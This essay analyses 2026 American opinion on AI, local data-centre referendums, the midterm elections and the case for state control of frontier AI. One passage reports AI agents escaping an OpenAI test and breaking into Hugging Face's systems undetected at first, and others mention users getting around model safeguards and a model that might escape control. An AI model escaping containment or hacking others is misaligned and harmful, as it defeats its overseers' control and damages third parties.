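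Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, because the question is about what AI "could potentially" do. Yudkowsky's statement allows for no outcome but extinction, so even someone who puts the chance at 40% could honestly reject it. The share of people who consider extinction a serious prospect is probably closer to the two middle figures, at around three in ten.

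The ABC poll gives the fairest comparison because the same people were asked about each risk in the same way. Twice as many saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. Even more, 73%, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI.

By contrast, Bryson Gillette's respondents hardly distinguished between dangers. When the firm asked about superhuman AI, 66% called extinction a good reason not to build it, but 65% said the same about the concentration of power and 61% about changes to human society and values. This suggests that some answers about extinction reflect general unease.

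Only some of these objections arise because AI is becoming more capable. People fear losing their jobs as AI does more of the work, and some fear a catastrophe if it one day does nearly all of it. Anger about electricity bills and distrust of executives don't depend on what AI can do, so a backlash driven by those grievances might call for different policies.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed minds

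An incident in July 2026 was something like a natural test of Slovic's idea about accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack.

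By Slovic's account this should have been a powerful signal because, although nobody died, one of the world's leading developers had lost control of its systems without noticing at first. Then in September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown.

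Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, before and after all this. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share who expected more good was 34% both times. March's margin of error was 3.3 points, so opinion could have worsened by two or three points without the polls detecting it, but a large shift is very unlikely.

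Other polls point to a modest rise. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That was the highest figure since the pollster first asked in March, but a three-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance, and the August poll was also taken after the break-in. YouGov was more emphatic, titling the results of its 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

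Over a longer period, any rise in concern has been uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Surveys three years apart can't isolate the effect of one summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans the same questions twice in 2026, but it can't isolate that effect either, because the second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

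The Quinnipiac question may have been the wrong one for detecting the effect of the break-in, because an attack on a company that most people have never heard of needn't change their view of AI in their own daily life. The attack could still have made them more afraid of hacking, which topped the list of risks in October, but the ABC poll has no earlier figure for comparison. The event may also have been too abstract, since the Hugging Face attack consisted of messages between computers, with nothing as visible as the cooling towers and evacuation at Three Mile Island. Even after the attack, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about people who use AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

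Warnings from insiders may reach more people than news of accidents does. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four people in Britain told Opinium in September that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. These answers were self-reported, and most of these people had cut back rather than stopped. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of the public still used it every week.

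The evidence from 2026 doesn't support the idea that every alarming incident will turn the public against AI. But we can infer little from it about how the public would react to an accident that kills people or cuts off their electricity, which is closer to what most forecasters have in mind.

### Whether people care enough to act

Giving an opinion in a poll demands almost nothing of a person. Political scientists distinguish the direction of an opinion from its importance, which is how much it affects what a person does, such as how they vote. Large majorities of Americans have long favoured background checks for gun buyers, but opponents have often won because they care more about the subject.

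Far more voters worry about AI than treat it as a priority. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. By comparison, in the scenario *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027.

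Sceptics can add that people keep using the technology. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023, and Gottfried and colleagues found that far more people thought chatbots helped their productivity than hurt it. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Part of this gap has nothing to do with AI, since YouGov has found that Americans are more positive about their own lives than about other people's on many subjects.

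People's use of AI is weaker evidence that they approve of it than it may seem. Some use it because their work requires it, and one person who gives up a chatbot does nothing to protect their job or slow down OpenAI. People can also use AI and want stricter rules for it, just as drivers can want stricter speed limits.

Question wording is a more serious problem for anyone who quotes a single number. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 52% did in Gallup's. This is largely why Gallup finds that 39% expect more harm than good, while Quinnipiac, which offers no middle answer, finds 55%. Roser excluded polls that recruit volunteers online because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 believed the Holocaust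 was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample. YouGov also uses a volunteer panel, so its 22% on superintelligence and 71% on speed deserve more caution than Pew's figures.

But question wording affects the size of the majority much more than which side it is on. In all five of Roser's surveys, negative views outnumbered positive ones. Strong feelings are also almost entirely negative. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Few people base their vote on opposition to AI, but almost nobody feels strongly enough to defend AI. If an event made AI a leading issue, politicians who attacked AI companies would meet little resistance from other voters.

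It is less clear that those voters would want the government to take over. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Yet 67% of Americans told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A smaller share, 59%, lacked confidence in the companies.

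## How public opposition reaches elections and laws

Public opposition has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it. That took a year in Piqua, a small city in Ohio, where commissioners approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. In November 2026, residents voted two to one to ban new data centres above 25 megawatts and removed three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

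Campaigners in towns like Piqua had help from a statewide coalition of lawyers and residents, which drafted ballot language with more than a dozen communities, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). One group, Conserve Ohio, now wants to put a ban on big data centers into the state constitution in 2027. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the group had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000. The requirement is 10% of the votes cast for governor, so this year's high turnout raised the number needed.

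The path from grievance to law usually has four steps: residents object to a particular building, an organization gives them a legal text, candidates for higher office take up the cause, and some of those candidates win. The demand can change along the way. People in Piqua wanted to stop a building, but in the Senate the same anger led to the Ratepayer Protection Act, a failed Republican bill that would have stopped data centres from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households.

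### Why opposition settles on data centres

A data centre is a large, often noisy building, and its developer usually needs zoning approval, water, a power connection and sometimes a tax break. Local officials make many of these decisions, and a few thousand angry voters can remove them from office. Training a model requires no local permit, and neighbours can't tell whether the machines inside are training a frontier model or storing photographs. People who fear losing their jobs to AI therefore end up at the same zoning meetings as people who fear that their wells will run dry.

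People oppose data centres for different reasons. When a survey by political scientists writing in The Conversation (2026) asked Americans to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% utility bills. Bills came up much less often than in Quinnipiac's March poll, which listed them as a possible reason. People evidently agree that bills are a problem when prompted, but they think of water and land first. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of fear of AI. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them.

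The opposition was already organized before 2026. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility, their first wins in statewide races for state office in nearly two decades. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said data centres were a close second to affordability among voters' concerns, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a tracking site had counted at least 268 local opposition groups in 37 states, and developers had cancelled projects worth more than $260 billion that year. The $260 billion figure overstates the protesters' effect if some developers cancelled because they lacked money or electricity, or moved their projects to a friendlier county.

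### The midterm elections of 3 November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026), they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, and by the morning after the election they had at least 54 seats in the Senate and 228 in the House. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Several of those states are hubs for data-centre construction.

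Voters also decided directly on data centres, and the industry lost almost everywhere, though trackers differ on the number of votes. In the most quoted count, 40 of 41 local measures went against the industry. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* traces that count to the election site Ballotpedia and the broadcaster CNBC. The polling firm Redbud Consulting found 47 referendums in 12 states, and restrictions won 44 of the 45 with complete results, according to Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*.

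All the data-centre measures were local, and no state voted for a ban, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests that whole states did. The Conversation also wrongly refers to an outright ban on data-centre construction in Ohio. Some reports count 18 measures in Ohio and others 21, because voters in 18 communities took part but those in Wilmington voted separately on four parcels of land. According to WVXU's list of unofficial results, 11 of the 21 measures were bans, which won about 73% of the vote on average. Only three of the bans, in Hubbard, Granville and Upper Sandusky, covered data centres of every size.

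The other Ohio measures were less restrictive than bans. In Grove City, where the margin was among the narrowest, 54.6% voted to require a citywide vote on large projects. The measure in the village of Perry requires developers to post a bond to back their promises about jobs and tax revenue before they receive any incentives. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* argued from measures like these that voters were demanding better terms and had not rejected data centres. That argument fits only about half of the Ohio measures, since just over half were bans.

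The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large industrial projects are approved. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that a data centre was already being built there and that local leaders persuaded residents that restrictions would cost the town revenue. Projects elsewhere that already have permits will mostly go ahead too, so the November votes will affect what companies can build in a few years more than the computing power they have now.

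### Whether data centres decided the election

The Ohio Senate race is the strongest case that opposition to data centres changed an election result. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and attacked him over tax breaks for developers. According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), an internal memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee said data centres hurt Husted more than any other issue in the race. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). With that margin, the issue could have decided the outcome if it led one voter in forty to switch from Husted to Brown.

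Texas Governor Greg Abbott had called his state the epicentre of AI development, but during the campaign he said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, replied that the pause existed in name only, and she beat him. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety campaign group, thought changing course earlier would have helped Abbott, but probably not enough for him to win, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

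The national exit polls are consistent with both views. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Many reports added the two figures and wrote that 56% of voters had been influenced. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter of voters called data centres crucial, but the Associated Press concluded that the issue was not particularly motivating, since far more voters called corruption and the cost of living crucial. The AP's reading is safer, because a voter can call any number of issues crucial and the figure means little unless it is compared with those for other issues. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted Republican.

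In an August survey of 1,000 adults reported in The Conversation, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Part of this gap exists because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres. But opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats when compared with people of similar party, ideology and demographic characteristics who did not oppose data centres.

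This doesn't prove that opposition to data centres changed anyone's vote. Two independents of the same age and ideology may differ in how angry they are about prices or Trump, for example, and that anger could cause both their opposition to data centres and their Democratic vote. People who already liked a Democratic candidate could also have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. And the survey recorded voting intentions in August, so it can't show what people did in November or how many votes changed.

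Changes over time are somewhat better evidence. In YouGov's surveys, 54% of voters living within about a mile of a data centre planned to vote Democratic in May and 61% did in October, Mother Jones reports. The national share rose from 53% to 55%, so the increase was five points larger near data centres. Few people live that close to one, though, so the estimate for them is imprecise and the direct effect on a state would be small. If they made up 5% of the electorate, an extra five points would add only a quarter of a point to the Democrats' total. Any larger effect must have come through advertising and electricity bills, which also reach people who live farther away.

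The Democrats' victory had several other causes. Voters named high prices, corruption and the conflict involving Iran, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, and the president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, called talk of a data-centre election "wish-casting". He has reasons to want that to be true, but he is probably right about the country as a whole. Democrats would have complained about costs and favours for the rich anyway, and data centres gave them a vivid example.

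Politicians may act before anyone establishes why an election was lost, and a mistaken belief about the cause can change policy as much as a correct one. The Republican memo predicted that if Husted lost and data centres were blamed, everyone in politics would avoid the next data centre. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to a count by the project Data Center Watch.

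### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress. Public First, which has funding from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

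The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Its clearest success came in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, but he lost. The victory also had drawbacks for Leading the Future. After protests by OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. In the autumn, a closely linked committee put $4.8 million into the campaign of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

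Campaigns also spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, several times what the two AI networks spent in total. Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one. An industry committee can still defeat one legislator in a primary that few people follow, but it has much less effect once an issue is on television every night.

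Money may matter more after the election, because Leading the Future only needs to block bills, which is easier than passing them. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the group can't rely on every candidate it helped. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after the group spent more than $2 million supporting him.

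### Demands aimed at frontier AI

None of the November ballot measures limits what a company may train. Other demands do address frontier AI, and some come from inside the industry. In July 2026 the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

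Evaluators inside the companies could tell outsiders sooner about dangerous abilities or lost control, but they couldn't stop a training run unless a contract or a law gave them that power. Only the second and third steps would slow anything down, and no company can take those alone. Rivals who agree among themselves to hold back products also risk an antitrust case. Sceptics can add that Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour rules it already meets. The proposal still goes further than American law now requires.

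California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of such dangers. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Disclosure makes it easier to hold a company responsible afterwards, but the company doesn't need permission to train or release a model. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, won a seat in Congress in November.

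In Congress, the most radical proposals come from members who don't control the agenda. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", but he uses the term for AI in general, so he and Sanders are not talking about quite the same thing.

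Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, has named electricity costs from data centres as a priority. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants a federal agency with power over AI developers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (2026). Trahan's bill would change frontier AI more than Schumer's priority would, because a company that paid for its own electricity could still train any model it liked.

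Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and he promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto". The Senate also requires 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and Democrats have too few seats to reach that alone. Some Republicans might help, such as Senator Josh Hawley, who has proposed making AI developers liable for harm. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president, and Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. New rules in 2027 are therefore more likely to come from the states, while Congress mostly investigates.

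### The China argument

The main domestic argument against these restrictions is that they would give China the lead in AI. Trump told technology executives in September, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser". Jay Clayton, who heads his AI task force, makes a similar argument. Trump has also applied this argument to data centres, which he considers critical to beating China, according to Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026).

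The argument that regulating AI would help China holds only if the proposed rules would slow American companies substantially, Chinese companies wouldn't slow down too, and the lost ground would matter. Its strength therefore depends on the rule. America's advantage over China rests largely on computing power, so a wave of data-centre bans could shrink it considerably, but having to publish a safety plan would cost a company worth $2 trillion almost nothing. Public opposition is strongest against data centres, where restrictions could do the most to help China.

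Critics reply that a lead is of little use if Chinese spies can steal the models, and that security rules would protect it better than speed would. They also doubt that being first to build a system nobody can control would make Americans safer. Defenders can answer that a Chinese company might build the same system a few months later with fewer precautions. Whether that answer holds depends on how the race between the two countries works, which opinion polls can't show.

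Polls suggest that Americans want the United States to lead in AI but also want AI developed carefully. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, about eight in ten said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% also wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. A September Quinnipiac poll found similar support for safety standards. Both pollsters presented slower development as the downside. If they had said that China would take the lead, support for caution would probably have been lower, though it would have to fall far to drop below a majority.

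After the campaign, Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology and telecoms companies, said that "beat China" did not resonate at all in places where it needed to. People who worry about their water supply may accept that China is a rival but see no reason why their own town should bear the burden of competing with it. The argument can fail with voters and still decide policy, because the support of the president and 34 senators is enough to sustain a veto.

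### What happened to nuclear power

American nuclear power shows how much local and national opposition can hold back a technology that the government supports. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public turned further against nuclear power and regulators tightened their rules. American utilities completed no reactor ordered after the accident until 2023, when one started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

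Public opposition was only one cause of the decline in nuclear reactor orders. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident made a recovery much less likely. AI companies are in a stronger position because demand for their computing power is still growing quickly and they can pay a reluctant town more than a struggling utility could.

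Opponents were most effective where the law gave them a veto. After the accident, federal rules required an evacuation plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County in New York decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate Long Island and refused to take part in a plan for the Shoreham plant. The utility built the reactor for about $6 billion but never ran it commercially. Towns like Piqua have a similar power over data centres through zoning votes, and they can use it before anyone has spent the money to build.

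Most reactors already running stayed open, and utilities finished dozens more that they had started building. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to about 20% in the early 1990s, so the industry grew for more than a decade after the public had turned against it. A similar lag in AI would leave time for several generations of models.

The opposition also did little to restrain the military. The navy kept its nuclear submarines, and in the 1980s the government built more, along with new nuclear missiles and bombers. The Trump administration now wants to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into data centres with their own power stations. Local zoning generally can't stop the federal government from building on its own land.

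## The case for and against a government takeover of frontier AI

American voters in 2026 wanted limits on data centres, and most supported safety standards for AI companies. The government could meet both demands without running any of those companies. The usual argument that it will end up running them rests on national security, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known version. It has five premises:

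1. Advanced AI will be decisive for national security.
2. States do not leave that kind of power in private hands.
3. Companies cannot protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service.
4. Only a state can pay for, or permit, computing on the scale required.
5. A crisis will make officials act.

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft by itself requires a government project, so showing that companies can afford the computers does not refute him.

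Some people in the industry also expect a takeover. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that momentum was on the side of those who want to nationalize the AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). His reasoning is more political than military, since he thinks an industry that threatens white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military is inviting nationalization. Palantir sells to the military, so he has an interest in saying this. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

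### Whether AI resembles the bomb or electricity

Aschenbrenner expects the entire American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which the government developed as a weapon before companies used it to generate power.

The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, from mid-2024, accepts that AI will be essential to armies but argues that this needn't lead to a government takeover. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity, steel or explosives. Governments buy these things, often as one customer among many, and keep only the last few steps of weapons production secret. A rival with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state directly oversees so much of the supply chain.

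If this is right, a lot depends on how much the armed forces must add to a model before it is useful to them. In 2024 they would have had to add a great deal. On its own, GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, but it solved 14–23% when a product called Devin gave it tools and a way of working. The armed forces could buy a model like that openly and guard only what they added to it.

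A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied that the additions are easy to build, and that the commenter's own start-up had built effective ones in a few months with a few engineers. The hard part, the commenter argued, is making the chips and assembling perhaps $100 billion worth of them. Training a model is like enriching uranium in this respect, because a thief who copies the finished weights gets the result without doing that work. The reply is stronger now than in 2024 because models can carry out much longer tasks on their own. But it is a reason to guard the weights, which the state could do without owning them.

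Aschenbrenner supports the second premise by asking readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. But a state can control a weapon without owning the factory that makes it. Boeing was a private company when it built the B-29 bomber, and today it can sell stealth fighters only to the government.

Unlike Boeing, an AI company can keep running its product after selling it and can refuse particular uses. Anthropic supported lawful national security work except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to those exceptions, and The Cairo Review describes the dispute as being about who sets the limits. Once commanders depend on a model, they will want to be sure that no executive can withdraw it. This gives the government a strong motive to remove the company's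 power to refuse, but a contract or a legal order might achieve that without a takeover.

### Stolen weights as a reason for state control

Aschenbrenner thinks keeping out Chinese intelligence would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, less freedom to quit and physical protection for the data centres. He thinks a private company probably can't do this without extensive help from the intelligence agencies.

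*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 is meant to stop sophisticated criminals and disloyal employees. Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set out that level's requirements. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have begun level 4.

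*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because companies don't publish their weaknesses and spies keep their successes secret. Still, few people argue that any developer has reached level 5, so the premise is probably true of the companies today.

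It is harder to show that companies could never reach security level 5. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. A company that had to reach level 5 before selling its best model would have a very strong financial incentive to do so. Trade secrets about how to train models are harder to protect than weights, because they also exist in conversations and in people's heads. But a later RAND report on these secrets calls the problem "not intractable" and says companies can take practical steps to reduce the risk substantially.

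State control does not guarantee secrecy. The army ran the Manhattan Project with guarded sites and censored mail, but Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still passed on the bomb's design. Forethought expects a single national project to attract earlier and more serious attacks than several companies would. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, but it could have more people and buildings to protect if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced.

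Aschenbrenner's best answer is that there may not be much time. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals, and most companies will put it off until somebody forces them. This is a good argument for compulsory security, but officials could impose that while leaving the companies private.

### What an "AI Manhattan Project" could buy

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Berg and Ho (2025), who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* what such a project could achieve if the government started it, pooled the companies' computing power and spent as large a share of GDP as the most famous US crash programmes did. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

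The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion a year at the economy's size in 2025. The Apollo programme reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho suppose that a project spends that much a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If the project trained one model for 100 days and used 40% of the chips' capacity, the training run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second estimate, based on the growth of Nvidia's American sales, is about 3 × 10²⁹.

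Berg and Ho's final estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the existing trend. A project that spent only the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would reach half their first estimate, or about 3,000 times GPT-4's compute.

Electricity would not be the main obstacle. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority.

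Projected private spending weakens the claim that only a state can pay for frontier AI. Berg and Ho found that if Nvidia's sales kept growing, American companies would spend about as much on AI hardware anyway as the Apollo budget. Spread over six years, Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion to its computing partners would come to about $150 billion a year, more than the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending.

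A government takeover could merge competing AI projects. Pooling the country's AI chips would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, which Berg and Ho think would bring progress forward by about a year. Antitrust law makes it hard for competing companies to do this themselves. The state could also move a project ahead of other customers in the queue for power stations, or build where a town can't vote against it, but it could do both for private companies too.

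The estimate is partly out of date. Nobody had pooled the companies' chips by December 2026, so a project that began now would almost certainly not finish by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho also leave out some likely delays. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and researchers need time to run smaller experiments before they risk months of computing on one very large model.

### Whether a crisis would lead to a takeover

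Four kinds of event could move the US government closer to taking over frontier AI, according to The Cairo Review. A model might cross a recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology. Officials might learn of a major advance too late to evaluate it. The armed forces might come to depend on private models, or China might make a sudden breakthrough.

A takeover also depends on the crisis coming early enough. One commenter on LessWrong feared that governments might not be alarmed enough to act until AI could do research by itself. By then, the necessary methods and chips might be so widespread that many others could build the same thing within a year, and seizing one company would achieve little. Governments would have a better chance if AI became able to do many ordinary jobs first and automating research took several more years of much larger investment, because they could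 use that time to take control of the computing power. Another commenter replied that governments would get involved even if they were late, since officials could go to the company and propose working together.

But working together falls well short of a takeover. In an emergency, officials need measures they can take within days, and buying or seizing a $2 trillion company would take longer. In June 2026, when officials worried that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, they restricted access to the model and left the company in private hands. A crisis makes government control more likely, but the first measures will probably be narrow.

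### Control without ownership

The main rival forecast is soft nationalization. People who expect it agree that fear for national security will lead the government to intervene, but they think full ownership would be a last resort. American politicians mostly believe that private competition gave the country its lead in AI, and would be reluctant to give up that competition. Many frontier developers are parts of much larger companies, so the government would have to separate Google's AI researchers, for example, from its search engine and cloud business. Milder measures can also satisfy most security concerns at a much lower cost.

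The government could tighten those measures one at a time:

| Area | Mild measure | Stronger measure | Severe measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular reports from the company | Inspections and early access to models | Permanent officials inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | A joint committee of officials and executives | Board members and executives chosen by the government |
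| Training | Notice of large training runs | Approval before each large run | A ban on runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Identity checks | Approval of major contracts | A state agency as the only distributor |

Several of these have American precedents. Nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants, and in the First World War the War Industries Board brought officials and businessmen together to direct production. The Cairo Review expects the government to demand information from AI companies first, then require its permission for some training runs and releases, and then tie the companies closely to secret defence work. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, patents and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

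Soft nationalization is the more likely outcome, but partly because even a reporting rule would count as a small step towards it. A stricter test is whether the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model. Requiring government approval before each training run would meet that test, so it would be a real transfer of power even if the state owned no shares.

The argument against full ownership also depends on the companies staying rich. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argued that the AI companies might never make lasting profits, because models lose their value within months and competitors give away versions that are nearly as good. It proposed that, if the companies collapsed, the government should take them over as national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities.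 The price and the shareholders' lawsuits would matter much less in a bankruptcy. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they were failing, not for national security reasons. Anthropic's record stock offering in November makes a takeover through bankruptcy look unlikely for now, though a high share price doesn't mean that a company will be profitable.

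### Whether a takeover would make AI safer

A government takeover of frontier AI could be a mistake even if it is likely. The strongest argument for one is safety, because that is where private competition does the most harm. Suppose some tests suggest that the next model might escape control, and a three-month delay would allow a better check. A company that waits may fall behind a rival that doesn't, whereas a single national project could wait without being overtaken by a domestic rival.

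Aschenbrenner also doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion, in which officials would have to make life-or-death decisions every week based on ambiguous evidence. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he prefers it to a group of start-ups under commercial pressure.

A single project has another advantage, even if none of the companies would rush, because each project that builds superintelligence is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If four projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their systems, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 19%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 19%.

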